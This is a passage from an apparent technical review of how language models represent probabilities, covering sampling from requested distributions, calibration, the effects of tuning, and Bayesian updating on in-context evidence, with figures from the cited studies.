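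Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models*, needed a score for a model that generates several tokens at a time and has no explicit probabilities. Their solution, BrierLM, estimates a Brier score from two samples. Given some human text, draw two continuations x₁ and x₂ and compare them with the real continuation y:

score = [x₁ = y] + [x₂ = y] − [x₁ = x₂]

Each bracket is 1 if the two items match and 0 if they don't. The score averages 2P(y) − ΣP(x)², which is 1 minus the Brier score summed over all options, so higher is better. The last term penalises a model for repeating itself. For a coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time, a model that always answers "heads" averages 0.40, while one that answers "heads" 70 percent of the time averages 0.58. Plain accuracy would rank the model that always answers "heads" higher.

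Shao and colleagues calculate BrierLM by computing the score for sequences of one, two, three and four tokens, taking the geometric mean and multiplying by 100. Across conventional models and training checkpoints, BrierLM had a correlation of −0.97 with log loss. That makes it a good substitute for log loss when an interface hides the probabilities but lets a researcher have the model continue a given text. It also shares the main limitation of log loss here, which is that it can't detect drift over a page. Every BrierLM test starts from human text and covers at most four tokens, and a paraphrase gets no credit.

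### Comparing a model with several human writers

All the tests described so far pool texts from many prompts. A model could match people overall and still be too varied after one prompt and too repetitive after another. Researchers need several human continuations of the same prompt to check for this.

Giulianelli, Baan and colleagues (2023), in *What Comes Next?*, measured how much pairs of responses to the same input differed in words, grammar and meaning, and compared the average difference between two human responses with that between two model responses. Their datasets had at least five human responses to each input and covered translation, sentence simplification, story writing and conversation. The models varied more than people did in story writing and conversation, and less in translation and simplification. Common changes to the sampling method made little difference.

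A model's responses can vary by the right amount and still have the wrong content, so Giulianelli and colleagues also measured distances between model and human responses. Their human baselines have flaws. In the conversation data, each annotator could write up to three replies and was told to avoid short generic ones, which probably made the human replies more varied than normal speech. If so, the finding that the conversational model varied too much is stronger, because normal speech would vary even less. But the models were small, such as GPT-2 Large and DialoGPT, and the results may not carry over to larger or tuned models.

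Ilia and Aziz (2024), in *Predict the Next Word*, reduced the task to one word, which allows an exact comparison of distributions. They used 2,687 openings from 55 English passages, and about 40 people had continued each opening with a single word. They sampled words from several models and computed the total variation distance from the human answers. As a baseline, they split the respondents into two groups and compared the groups with each other. They also computed ECE, counting the word in the original passage as correct.

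| Source of the answers | Distance from human answers | ECE on the original word |
|---|---|---|
| Another group of people | 0.42 | 0.11 |
| GPT-2 | 0.64 | 0.02 |
| GPT-2 at temperature 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| BLOOM, 176 billion parameters | 0.61 | 0.07 |
| ChatGPT, 40 separate requests | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| ChatGPT, one request for 40 words | 0.82 | 0.10 |

The baseline of 0.42 is high because small groups differ by chance, but every model's distance is clearly larger. Ilia and Aziz had to replace about 60 percent of GPT-2's distributions with human ones before its distances looked like the baseline. GPT-2 did worst where people disagreed most. Grouping words by part of speech or by meaning gave similar results, so synonyms alone don't explain the gap.

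GPT-2 is better calibrated than the people are, as measured by ECE. Ilia and Aziz conclude that ECE is unreliable for this purpose and advise researchers against using it. They are right that ECE can't show whether a model reproduces human variety, but the two columns also use different reference distributions. One contains the words that authors wrote, which pretraining rewards a model for predicting, and the other contains the guesses of people reading someone else's passage. Readers may well favour predictable words more than authors do. Lowering GPT-2's temperature moved it closer to the readers' guesses and made it much worse calibrated on the authors' words, which fits this explanation, though the move towards the readers was small. Part of GPT-2's distance from the readers may therefore reflect the choice of task rather than a fault in the model.

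When ChatGPT answered in 40 separate requests, its answers were further from the readers' guesses than those of GPT-2 and BLOOM, and it was also far worse calibrated on the authors' words. Asking for 40 words at once lowered the ECE but took the answers even further from the human ones. ChatGPT differs from the two base models in more than its tuning, so the comparison can't show how much of the loss tuning caused, but the direction of the difference is consistent with the lower recall and entropy that other researchers found in most tuned models.

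## Sampling from a requested or real-world distribution

A researcher can test a model's sampling by naming a distribution in the prompt, collecting many draws and comparing their frequencies with the ones requested. For example, the prompt might ask for a flip of a coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time. The prompt then gives the correct frequencies, whereas in comparisons with human text researchers can only estimate the reference distribution. Most tuned models fail the sampling test badly, even when they can state the distribution correctly.

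### One reply or many

The researcher can collect the draws in independent calls, sending the same prompt many times and taking one draw from each reply, or in a batch, where one reply contains all the draws. In independent calls, the model has no access to its earlier answers, so the frequencies estimate the distribution that the prompt produces. In a batch, each draw can depend on the ones before it, so the model can correct the frequencies by adding tails after a run of heads. For a coin with a 70% chance of heads, a reply that repeats the same seven heads and three tails a hundred times has exactly the right frequencies, even though each flip is predictable from the pattern.

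In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) observed a milder form of this in Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for random digits in separate calls and listed all earlier draws in each prompt. The digits came up about equally often, but the model tended to move away from recent values. When the prompt listed only the last draw, successive draws were strongly correlated.

A measured share will usually differ somewhat from the target by chance. The typical size of this difference, called the standard error, is √(p(1 − p)/n) for n independent draws with target probability p. For 1,000 flips of a coin that should land heads 70 percent of the time, the standard error is about 1.4 percentage points, so a model that gives 85 percent heads is about ten standard errors off. With 100 flips, the standard error is 4.6 points, and the same result is just over three standard errors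 off. Earlier tests such as *Do LLMs Play Dice?* (2024), which asked for 100 draws in one reply, could easily miss errors of several points.

### How often models pass

*Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 15 distributions. These ranged from a coin weighted 70/30 to less familiar ones such as the Weibull distribution. Each model produced 1,000 draws from each distribution in one reply and another 1,000 in independent calls. A model passed if its p-value was above 0.01, meaning that a perfect sampler would produce a mismatch at least as large more than 1 percent of the time.

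In single replies, the median pass rate was 7 percent, or one distribution in 15, and the best model, GPT-4o, passed 40 percent. In independent calls, 10 of the 11 models passed no distributions, and Llama 4 Scout passed only the coin.

A perfect sampler would pass each test about 99 percent of the time, so bad luck can't explain these results. But a significance test doesn't measure the size of an error. With 1,000 flips of a coin that should land heads 70 percent of the time, a model fails if its share of heads is off by more than about 3.7 percentage points, so a model that gives 75 percent heads and one that gives 100 percent both fail.

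The distances in the same study show that many of the errors were large. For a coin, the Wasserstein distance is the error in the share of heads, so always giving the likelier answer produces a distance of about 0.30. In independent calls, six of the 11 models had distances of 0.31 or 0.32. (The small excess probably arose because the reference was itself a random sample.)

Passing is also weak evidence that a model can sample, because these tests don't depend on the order of the draws. The repeating list of seven heads and three tails would pass. GPT-4o's batch of coin flips missed its target by less than 0.01 percentage points, while 1,000 real flips typically miss by about one point, so the model may have been balancing the list rather than drawing independently. Zhao and colleagues tested two models at different list lengths, and batch errors rose steadily beyond 1,000 draws.

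The same problem affects practical tasks. Zhao and colleagues asked each of six models to write 1,000 medical multiple-choice questions, one per call, with the correct answers spread evenly over A, B, C and D. GPT-OSS-120B put the correct answer at C in 54.6 percent of its questions and at A in 4.5 percent, so a student who knew no medicine could get more than half of them right by always choosing C.

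They also requested descriptions of people in coats, with quotas for gender, ethnicity, height and coat colour. GPT-4o described no Hispanic people, although the quota was 20 percent, and made 33.5 percent of the people Asian instead of 6.5 percent. Llama 3.3 made 96 percent of the coats green, although seven colours should have been equally common. Setting only one quota at a time hardly helped, and the outputs passed only one of 20 tests.

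### Describing is easier than sampling

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) compares how well GPT-4o describes five simple distributions with how well it samples from them. The average total variation distance from the target was 0.03 for its descriptions. For samples requested one at a time, the distance was between 0.43 and 0.52 under eight prompts, including one that named the bias and one that asked for step-by-step reasoning. Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o answered "42" in 78 percent of calls. When the prompt ruled out 42, it answered "37" in 52 percent of calls.

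Describing a distribution is easier than sampling from it because a description has one right answer. For a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, a model can write "heads 0.7, tails 0.3" every time and be correct. To sample a flip correctly when it answers immediately, the model must give "heads" a token probability of 0.7, because the random choice of token is the only source of chance. Training that scores one reply at a time can reward a correct description, but a single reply of "heads" could come from either a good sampler or a model that always says "heads".

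Reasoning before the answer doesn't remove the need for a random choice. A model asked to say "heads" 70% of the time could plan to pick a number between 0 and 1 and say "heads" if it is below 0.7, but it would still have to pick the number at random. Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o's supposedly uniform numbers clustered around 0.55, with a standard deviation of 0.11 instead of the 0.29 of a uniform distribution, so most of them would produce "heads".

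Raising the temperature doesn't help much when the probabilities are this uneven. For some of these distributions, the log probability of GPT-4o's top answer was 14 nats higher than that of the next, which made the top answer more than a million times as probable. In a 70–30 split, the gap is ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85 nats. Reducing the gap from 14 nats to 0.85 would take a temperature of about 14/0.85, or 17, and the interface allows at most 2.

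### Base and tuned models

Base models spread their probability more widely than tuned models. Gu and colleagues asked two pairs of open models, each with a base and a tuned version, for a random digit and read the token probabilities of the ten digits. The base version of OLMo 3 7B gave each digit between 5.7 and 13.6 percent, while the tuned version gave 69.4 percent to "3". The total variation distance from a uniform distribution was about 0.11 for the base version and 0.65 for the tuned one. West and Potts (2025) report in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* that base models also do better at games that reward unpredictability, such as rock-paper-scissors.

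Jang and colleagues compared base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B on five target distributions, with 200 draws each. The table gives the range of total variation distances across the three models. The last two columns are for hypothetical samplers that either choose evenly among the options or always give a single most likely answer.

| Target shares (%) | Base models | Tuned models | Even choice | One answer |
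|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70, 30 | 0.03–0.15 | 0.02–0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 40, 10, 0, 10, 40 | 0.30–0.37 | 0.35–0.73 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 50, 20, 10, 10, 10 | 0.30–0.36 | 0.45–0.50 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Average, including a fair coin and an even choice from 1 to 5 | 0.19–0.20 | 0.34–0.54 | 0.18 | 0.54 |

The tuned models did worse on average than the base models in all three families, and tuned Qwen's average of 0.54 is what a model would get by always giving the same answer. But the base models did no better overall than a sampler that ignores the requested shares. They followed the 70–30 instruction to some extent and mostly failed on the two uneven five-way targets. Their advantage therefore comes largely from spreading probability widely, which helps when the target is even, so it is only weak evidence that they can follow a requested distribution.

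The harm from tuning builds up over successive stages. In OLMo 2, whose developers released the model from every stage, the average distance was 0.24 for the base model, 0.32 after training on example responses, 0.41 after preference training and 0.44 after reinforcement learning. Further pretraining on code did not cause similar harm in Qwen2.5.

The rise after training on example responses can occur even though that stage usually minimises log loss, a proper scoring rule. Minimising log loss fits the model to the examples it receives, and few training sets are likely to contain the same request for a coin flip many times, with heads and tails in the right proportions.

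### Verbalized rejection sampling

Rewording the request can make a model's samples more accurate, but not reliably. Xiao and colleagues asked models to sample from 101 coins, whose probability of giving a 1 ranged from 0 to 100 percent, and described each coin in four ways. Llama 3.1 70B had an average error of 25 percentage points when the prompt gave only the probability of a 1, and 12 points with the best wording, which gave the probabilities of both outcomes. The best wording differed between models, and longer reasoning did not consistently help.

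They therefore adapted rejection sampling, a standard statistical method that draws from an easy distribution and discards some of the draws. Their version, verbalized rejection sampling, works as follows for a 70 percent coin:

1. A program flips a fair coin.
2. The model receives the result along with descriptions of the fair coin and the 70 percent coin, and decides whether to keep the result.
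3. The program repeats this until it has enough accepted flips.

To get 70 percent heads from fair coin flips, the model should keep every head and 43 percent of tails. Out of 100 flips, it would then keep 50 heads and about 21 tails. If it keeps 60 percent of the tails instead, it ends up with 50 heads and 30 tails, or 62.5 percent heads. An error of 17 points in the decision therefore causes an error of 7.5 points in the sample. The method also benefits because the models reliably made the decisions that involve no chance, such as keeping every head.

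The method reduced Llama's average error across the four wordings from about 20 points to 6, and also helped the other three models tested. Part of the gain came from the new prompt, since holding the proposed result constant instead of flipping a coin still lowered the error to about 12 points. The model often miscalculated the acceptance probability, but instructions that corrected this made the full method slightly worse.

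The method still needs the model's decisions to vary. If the model rejected every tail, all the accepted flips would be heads, just as if it had always answered "heads". A program that can flip a fair coin can also flip a 70 percent coin, so for a distribution this simple it is easier to leave the model out.

Another remedy is to have the model generate the randomness itself. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a prompt that instructs the model to write a random 16-character string and base its choices on it. Small amounts of randomness in each character can add up, provided the model converts the string into a choice correctly. Gu and colleagues found that leading models could convert random numbers they were given into samples from simple distributions, so producing the randomness seems to be harder than converting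 it.

### Training models to sample

In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) tried to correct the token probabilities directly. They trained 12 models, with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters, on requests for numbers from 24 families of distributions, and tested them on 12 other families. They compared two versions of this method, which they call calibration fine-tuning.

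The soft-target version gives the model the correct probability of every next token. For a uniform number between 0 and 1, for example, each digit after "0." should have a probability of about 0.1. The hard-target version trains the model with ordinary log loss on many random draws, so the same request appears many times with different answers in the right proportions. The two versions performed similarly. Both reduced sampling error by a median factor of two to four, on both the unseen families and new settings of the familiar ones.

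Some of the gains carried over to ordinary language. On 102 requests such as naming a random city, 8 of the 12 models gave a larger share of distinct answers. For Qwen3 14B with soft targets, the share rose from 11 to 49 percent. This shows greater variety but not necessarily better calibration, because the prompts don't specify how often a city such as Paris should appear.

On the medical question task, most models placed the correct answers more evenly, but seven of them produced fewer usable questions with soft targets. Both versions of the method also tended to make the models worse at grade-school mathematics, which Baldelli and colleagues suggest may be due to training on short answers without reasoning. The method is most useful when nobody can list all the valid answers in advance, because a random-number generator is exact and uses less compute when the distribution is explicit.

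Reinforcement learning can also improve sampling if the reward for each draw depends on the others. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, use

reward = 2 × (target share of the outcome − its share among the other draws)

Suppose the target is 70 percent heads and a group of 64 draws contains 60 heads. Each head scores 2 × (0.70 − 59/63), or −0.47, and each tail scores 2 × (0.30 − 3/63), or +0.50, so training makes tails more likely. The training method rewards a draw only for scoring above the group's average, so giving every draw in the group the same score would not work.

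For a coin that should land heads 0.5 percent of the time, this training lowered a small Qwen model's token probability for "heads" from 67.8 to 4.1 percent, which is still about eight times the target. On unseen families of distributions, the model's median total variation distance from the target was still 0.38 higher than a perfect sampler would get by chance.

### Names and other real-world frequencies

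The reference distribution can also come from real-world data. A researcher can ask the model for a baby's name, a birthday or an occupation and compare the answers with birth records or employment statistics. Each birthday should come up about once in 365 draws, so a model that answers "15 March" in 5 percent of calls gives that date about 18 times as often as it should.

Language models have made very large errors when sampling names. *Forcing Diffuse Distributions out of Language Models* (2024) reports that Llama 2 produced the baby name "Aurora" about 100 times as often as its real frequency in the United States. Gemma gave "Anya" a probability of 40 percent, although the name didn't appear in the sample of real names. The prompts asked for random names, which could mean names drawn at their real frequencies or with equal probability, but 40 percent is far too high for "Anya" in either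 case.

*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) compares names in stories by 19 models with names in civil registries for English, Spanish, French and German. Some preferences persisted across languages, such as Gemini Flash Lite's preference for "Elias". A registry is a questionable standard for fiction because novelists may choose unusual names on purpose. To tell whether a model matches the world or its training text, a researcher would also need to count the names in comparable stories.

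For coin flips, people's answers are a third possible reference. *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails* (2024) asked six models to flip a fair coin and compared their answers with a human figure of 80 percent heads. At temperature 1, Qwen answered "heads" 81 percent of the time, GPT-4 89 percent and GPT-3.5 90 percent. Gemma and two Llama models always answered "heads". Qwen was close to the human figure, and the other five models favored heads more than people do.

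These results suggest that tuned models' answers often match neither real-world frequencies nor the frequencies in text. How often a favourite number appears in the training data can't fully explain why tuned models choose it so often, because base models had the same pretraining and much weaker preferences. The best evidence that base models match text is Ilia and Aziz's finding that GPT-2 was well calibrated on authors' word choices.

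### Probability matching

If a coin lands heads 70 percent of the time, a forecaster who predicts "heads" 70 percent of the time is probability matching, which means choosing each option as often as it is likely to occur. A calibrated model sampled at temperature 1 does this automatically. Always saying "heads" is the better strategy for guessing the outcome but fails to simulate a random flip, so researchers have to make clear which of the two they want the model to do.

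In some tasks, choosing at random is the best strategy. Gu and colleagues had three Gemini models act as a security patrol that inspects one of four servers, and told them to choose each with equal probability. An attacker who learns how often the patrol inspects each server will attack the one it inspects least. If the patrol follows the instruction, the attack succeeds 75 percent of the time. Against the Gemini models, it would have succeeded between 96.6 and 99.9 percent of the time, because each model had a server that it inspected in at most 3.4 percent of calls.

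## Updating on evidence in the prompt

A prompt can show a model a coin's past flips instead of stating its bias. The model then has to infer the probability of heads, and Bayes' rule gives the correct way to do it. Language models usually move their predictions in the right direction as examples accumulate, but the size of the change is less reliable and can depend on the order and format of the examples.

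### What Bayes' rule requires

Bayes' rule starts from a prior, which is a probability for each hypothesis before any evidence. It multiplies each prior probability by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to add up to 1. For a coin, the hypotheses are the possible chances of heads. If the prior treats every chance from 0 to 1 as equally likely (a uniform prior), then after k heads in n flips the probability of heads on the next flip is

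(k + 1) / (n + 2)

Seven heads in ten flips give 8/12, or 0.667, slightly below the observed 0.7 because the prior counts as one extra head and one extra tail. The order of the flips makes no difference.

The prediction should also stay the same on average when another flip comes in, because any expected change should already be included in it. This is called the martingale property. In the example, another head would raise the prediction to 9/13 (0.692) and a tail would lower it to 8/13 (0.615). Since heads has a probability of 0.667, the average is 0.667 × 0.692 + 0.333 × 0.615 = 0.667.

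A model that gives a different number may still be updating correctly, because the answer depends on its prior. Someone who is nearly sure that coins are fair, with a prior equivalent to having seen 50 heads and 50 tails, should answer 57/110, or 0.518, after seeing 7 heads in 10 flips. Researchers therefore have to distinguish a poor prior from mistakes in updating, such as giving new flips too much weight or letting their order matter.

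### Why next-token training could produce Bayesian inference

Log loss can reward a model for weighing hypotheses, even though its formula doesn't mention them. Suppose half the training documents list flips of a coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time, the other half list flips of a 30 percent coin, and the documents are unlabeled. A document that opens with seven heads and three tails is about 30 times as likely to come from the first coin, so the chance that its next flip is heads is 0.967 × 0.7 + 0.033 × 0.3, or 0.687. Average log loss is lowest when the model gives that probability, so a model that fits the documents perfectly must predict as if it had inferred how likely each coin was.

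*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) applies this idea to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt without a change to its weights. If a prompt lists "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and ends with "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability. In the paper's theory, every training document has a hidden concept, such as the usual layout of a short biography, which the model has to infer to predict later sentences. The examples in a prompt also share a concept, so the model can solve the task by the same inference.

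Prompts don't look like training documents, which makes the right concept harder to infer. A prompt that lists people's nationalities jumps from each nationality to another person's name, while a biography usually goes on to an occupation. Xie and colleagues prove that the model's most likely answer still becomes the best possible one as the examples accumulate, provided that each example adds more evidence for the right concept over every other concept than these unusual transitions can take away. If the net gain is 1.5 nats per example, five examples cut the odds of any other concept by a factor of about 1,800.

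The proof assumes that the model fits its training distribution exactly and that each document comes from a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between unobserved states and emits a token from each. It also assumes that the prompt's concept occurs in training and that separators such as line breaks aren't strong evidence for the wrong concept. Real models and text meet these conditions only roughly. The theorem covers only the model's most probable answer, so it doesn't imply that the probabilities are calibrated.

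Xie and colleagues trained small networks on synthetic documents of this kind. The networks learned from examples in the prompt, and the hidden concepts were crucial to this learning, but the networks' accuracy changed with the order of the examples. Larger networks also learned better in context than smaller ones with the same pretraining loss, which a theory about the training distribution alone can't explain.

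### Coin flips as examples

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, tested base and tuned versions of small open models, including Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2. They read each model's probabilities for "heads" and "tails", rescaled them to add up to 1, and computed the total variation distance between the result and the correct distribution.

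With no example flips in the prompt, every model gave heads a higher probability than tails. Stating the coin's bias in the prompt hardly changed the base models' predictions, which stayed at about 60 to 80 percent heads. Three example flips brought the predictions much closer to the target, but even 100 did not bring them all the way there. In the Pythia family of base models, which ranges from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, the largest model was usually further from the target than the smaller ones.

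Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models broadly update as Bayes' rule requires and that most of the error comes from poor priors, but another of their experiments makes this hard to accept in full. They showed models 100 flips in which the chance of heads dropped from 75 to 25 percent halfway through, and fitted a rule that multiplies the running counts of heads and tails by a number γ before adding each new flip. Setting γ = 1 gives the ordinary Bayesian calculation. A smaller γ gives older flips less weight, and in a long sequence the newest flip carries a share 1 − γ of the total weight.

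| Model | γ, base | γ, tuned | Weight of newest flip, base | Weight of newest flip, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 0.47 | 12% | 53% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.49 | 0.31 | 51% | 69% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.69 | 0.91 | 31% | 9% |

A Bayesian with a uniform prior who assumes a fixed coin gives the newest of 100 flips a weight of about 1 percent. Some forgetting is reasonable here because the coin did change. But each phase lasted 50 flips, and a predictor that puts more than half its weight on the latest flip is barely estimating the coin's bias. The errors therefore come from the weight given to recent evidence as well as from the prior. This weighting also makes order matter: three tails followed by seven heads would give a higher predicted probability of heads than seven heads followed by three tails. Gupta and colleagues report that tuned models generally forget faster, but that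 holds in only two of these three pairs.

### The martingale test

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) uses a test that doesn't require knowing the model's prior. The researchers showed a model some data, such as a series of coin flips, and had it generate many continuations. They then checked whether the average outcome across the continuations stayed the same from earlier flips to later ones. A Bayesian who thinks the order of the flips doesn't matter will pass this test, whatever their prior. The models tested were Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, and the instruction-tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

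After seeing 50 coin flips, most models stayed within the range of a reference Bayesian predictor when they generated the next 25. GPT-4 was the main exception. When they generated 100 flips, more models fell outside the range. GPT-3.5 did better than GPT-4 but worse than the larger GPT-3, and Falck and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may be the cause. When the data were numbers from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed in the main setting, and GPT-3.5 departed from the reference in other settings. Both tuned models also failed on written patient records in which a symptom raised the chance of a disease from 30 to 70 percent. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

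Some of the drift in long continuations could come from occasional errors, which build up with length as they do in generated prose. Falck and colleagues anticipated this, so they focused on short continuations and removed outliers.

Failing the test is also limited evidence of faulty updating, because an observer can fail it while following Bayes' rule perfectly. By the chain rule, a language model's probabilities for all continuations form a single joint distribution, so its prediction for flip 12 is automatically the average of what it would predict after each possible flip 11. The test instead checks whether flips 11 and 12 have the same predicted chance of heads. An observer who expected the coin to wear down and become fairer would give them different chances and fail. If one fixed coin produced all the flips, failure is still an error, but it is an error about how the chance of heads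 depends on position in the sequence, and it may come from a wrong expectation about what kind of sequence this is.

*LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* (Chlon, Khamis and colleagues, 2025) objects to treating such violations as a refutation and instead measures the extra log loss they cause relative to a Bayesian predictor. For example, a model that gives 0.60 where Bayes' rule gives 0.667 incurs less than 0.01 nats of extra loss on that flip. The paper found that model predictions were closer to the Bayesian answer than to the raw share seen so far, especially after few observations. After a single head, the raw share is 1 and the Bayesian answer is 0.667. Measuring the extra loss is better than a pass-or-fail test, but a low average loss doesn't help a user whose ordering of the examples produced a bad answer.

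The drift also appears outside artificial tasks. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B to answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly in a single reply, and read the probabilities of the options each time. On a commonsense question, Llama's average probabilities shifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. The models receive no new evidence about the question between answers, so the early shift is an effect of position.

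Kim and colleagues reduced the drift by starting the list with five answers sampled separately from the same model, and by training the model to make its early predictions match its later ones. With both changes, Llama's ECE on CommonsenseQA was 0.067, compared with 0.107 when it answered each question once in the normal way. With the five answers alone, the drift still shrank but ECE was 0.197, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a model can be consistent with itself and still badly calibrated.

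### How much evidence a prediction is worth

Under a uniform prior, one head in two flips and 20 heads in 40 both give a probability of 0.5 that the next flip is heads. One more head should move the first prediction to 0.6 but the second only to 0.512. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) call the current prediction the content of a belief and the amount of evidence behind it the belief's weight. They measured both in nine tuned open chat models with 8 to 397 billion parameters.

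Each prompt gave the old flips either as a full record or as a summary of the counts, and then added m new flips. Li and colleagues fitted

new prediction = c + a × (share of heads in old flips) + S × (share of heads in new flips)

and calculated the weight as m × a/S, which is the number of new flips that the old evidence is worth. For an ideal observer with 64 old flips, 16 new ones and a uniform prior, a is 64/82 and S is 16/82, so the weight is 64. A record and its summary should have the same weight, because the counts contain everything relevant.

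After 64 flips, the models updated as though they had seen between 20 and 53 flips when the evidence was a record, and between 9 and 151 when it was a summary. The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest. In Qwen3.8-27B, the record was worth 38 flips and the summary 151. The wording of the question also mattered, which a general tendency to trust summaries more or less than raw data doesn't explain. In Qwen3.5-397B, the same summary was worth 9 flips when the question asked how many heads to expect in the next hundred tosses and 25 when it asked for the probability of heads on the next toss, although an ideal observer would treat the two questions as equivalent.

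Layout also affected the predictions. When 16 new flips continued on the same line as the old record instead of starting on a new line, they had no effect on Llama 3.1 8B's next-flip prediction.

In these failures, the models give evidence the wrong weight, and writing down the counts largely corrects this. When three of the larger models reasoned before answering, they wrote out the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total. They then treated the same 64 flips as worth 58 to 67, whether the flips appeared as a record or a summary. If a model miscounted, its answer followed the miscount. Li and colleagues propose that without such reasoning the models keep no tally of the evidence and re-estimate it from the text each time. Among commercial models, GPT-6 Sol gave a summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight it gave the corresponding record, while Gemini 4 Argon and Claude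 Opus 5.5 gave both a weight near 64. Claude's reasoning step can't be switched off, so its result may also depend on written counts.

The same experiments qualify Gupta and colleagues' finding about stated biases. When the share of heads in a record of 64 flips rose by 10 points, Llama 3.1 8B's token probability for heads on the next flip rose by 7.4 points. When a rate reported by a source rose by 10 points, that probability changed by 0.1 points. But the reported rate did change the model's numerical estimate of the coin's bias, so whether the model appears to ignore stated probabilities depends on which output the researcher measures.

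### Training a model on Bayesian answers

If ordinary training doesn't produce reliable updating, developers can train for it directly. *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) studies three versions of Gemma 2 9B on a task with five rounds. In each round, the model recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user preferred. It has to infer how much the user cares about departure time, duration, stops and price. One version had no training on the task, the second learned from users' choices, and the third learned from the recommendations of a program that applies Bayes' rule exactly.

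The version that learned from the program agreed with the program's recommendations 84 percent of the time, and the version that learned from actual choices agreed 69 percent of the time. The untrained version agreed about a third of the time, which is near chance. Shuffling the earlier rounds did not significantly affect either fine-tuned version, so sensitivity to order was not the problem.

To find where the errors arose, Tsvilodub and colleagues estimated each model's beliefs about the user from its internal activations and put those estimates into the exact formula for choosing a flight. This raised agreement from 84 to 86 percent for the first model, which was trained on the program's answers, and from 69 to 78 percent for the second, which was not. The first model was therefore using nearly all the information in its beliefs, and most of its remaining errors came from the beliefs themselves.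 The second had worse beliefs and also used them poorly. When the researchers inserted a different belief into the activations, the first model's recommendations correctly changed or stayed the same in 77 percent of cases, with equal weight given to cases that called for a change and cases that didn't. The second model scored 52 percent, close to chance.

The model learned less from users' actual choices than from the program's recommendations, which is a little surprising. With enough data, minimising log loss on users' choices should also lead to Bayesian predictions, for the same reason as in the example with two kinds of coin. The gap probably arose because training stopped well short of that optimum and because one user's choice is a noisier training signal than the program's recommendation. The measure also favours the version trained on the program's recommendations, since it counts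 agreement with the program rather than with users.

### Inference or copying

Coin flips can't show whether a model is inferring anything or only copying earlier tokens. If seven of ten past flips were heads, a model could add one head and one tail to the list and copy one of the twelve results at random. It would then produce heads with probability 8/12, which is exactly the Bayesian answer under a uniform prior. A model that only copied in this way would pass every coin test. Copying could also explain why the repeated answers in the experiment by Kim and colleagues stabilized, because the model had a growing list of its own answers to imitate.

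Language models contain induction heads, which find earlier occurrences of the current token and raise the probability of whatever followed it. To separate this copying from inference, researchers need a task where the examples share a structure beyond their frequencies. In one such task, 16 unrelated words have fixed places on a hidden map, the prompt lists a random walk between neighbouring words, and the model predicts the next one. Earlier work found that Llama 3.1 8B's activations came to mirror the map as the walk got longer, and critics replied that induction heads were enough to explain its predictions.

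In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) gave the base version of this model a mixture of walks on a grid and a ring. When the mixture had equal shares of each, the activations contained both maps at once, in separate directions. They argue that copying local transitions would have produced a single blend. The model also needed more evidence to settle on the grid than on the ring, which they interpret as a preference for simpler structures because the grid has more connections. But they tested only two maps, so the result could come from another difference between the grid and the ring.

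They then changed the activations to see whether the predictions would change to match. Replacing the activation at the last word with one from a walk on the other map transferred almost the whole preference for that map, even for connections missing from the receiving prompt. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the inserted activation came from a prompt that displayed the other map, so it could already contain copied transitions, and because the effect was strongest in late layers, close to the output. In a more informative test, they added the average difference between grid and ring activations, calculated from separate prompts. This moved the predictions 45 percent of the way towards the grid, while adding random directions had almost no effect. Predictions about connections missing from the prompt were much harder to shift.

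Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that inference and copying operate together. The evidence suggests that the model represents which map it is on, but it doesn't show that the model can work out a connection it has never seen. A stricter test would leave one connection of the grid out of the prompt and check whether the model predicts it.

*Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* (2026) provides further evidence for inference. Small Qwen models read letters generated by an unfamiliar hidden Markov model, and the correct probabilities of the hidden states could be recovered from their activations. This included a component that matters only for predicting letters after the next one, which a mechanism that only copied next letters would not need. However, information in the activations doesn't always influence the output, as the flight model trained on users' choices showed.

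Tuning left this information almost intact. But when the researchers rewarded two base models for predicting the right class of letter, without constraining them to stay near their original predictions, the log-odds of the models' predictions grew by a factor of ten to twenty. A tenfold increase turns a 60 percent probability into 98 percent. Some of the overconfidence of tuned models may therefore arise after they have formed a reasonable estimate, when they convert it into an output.

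## Matching the spread of answers in population surveys

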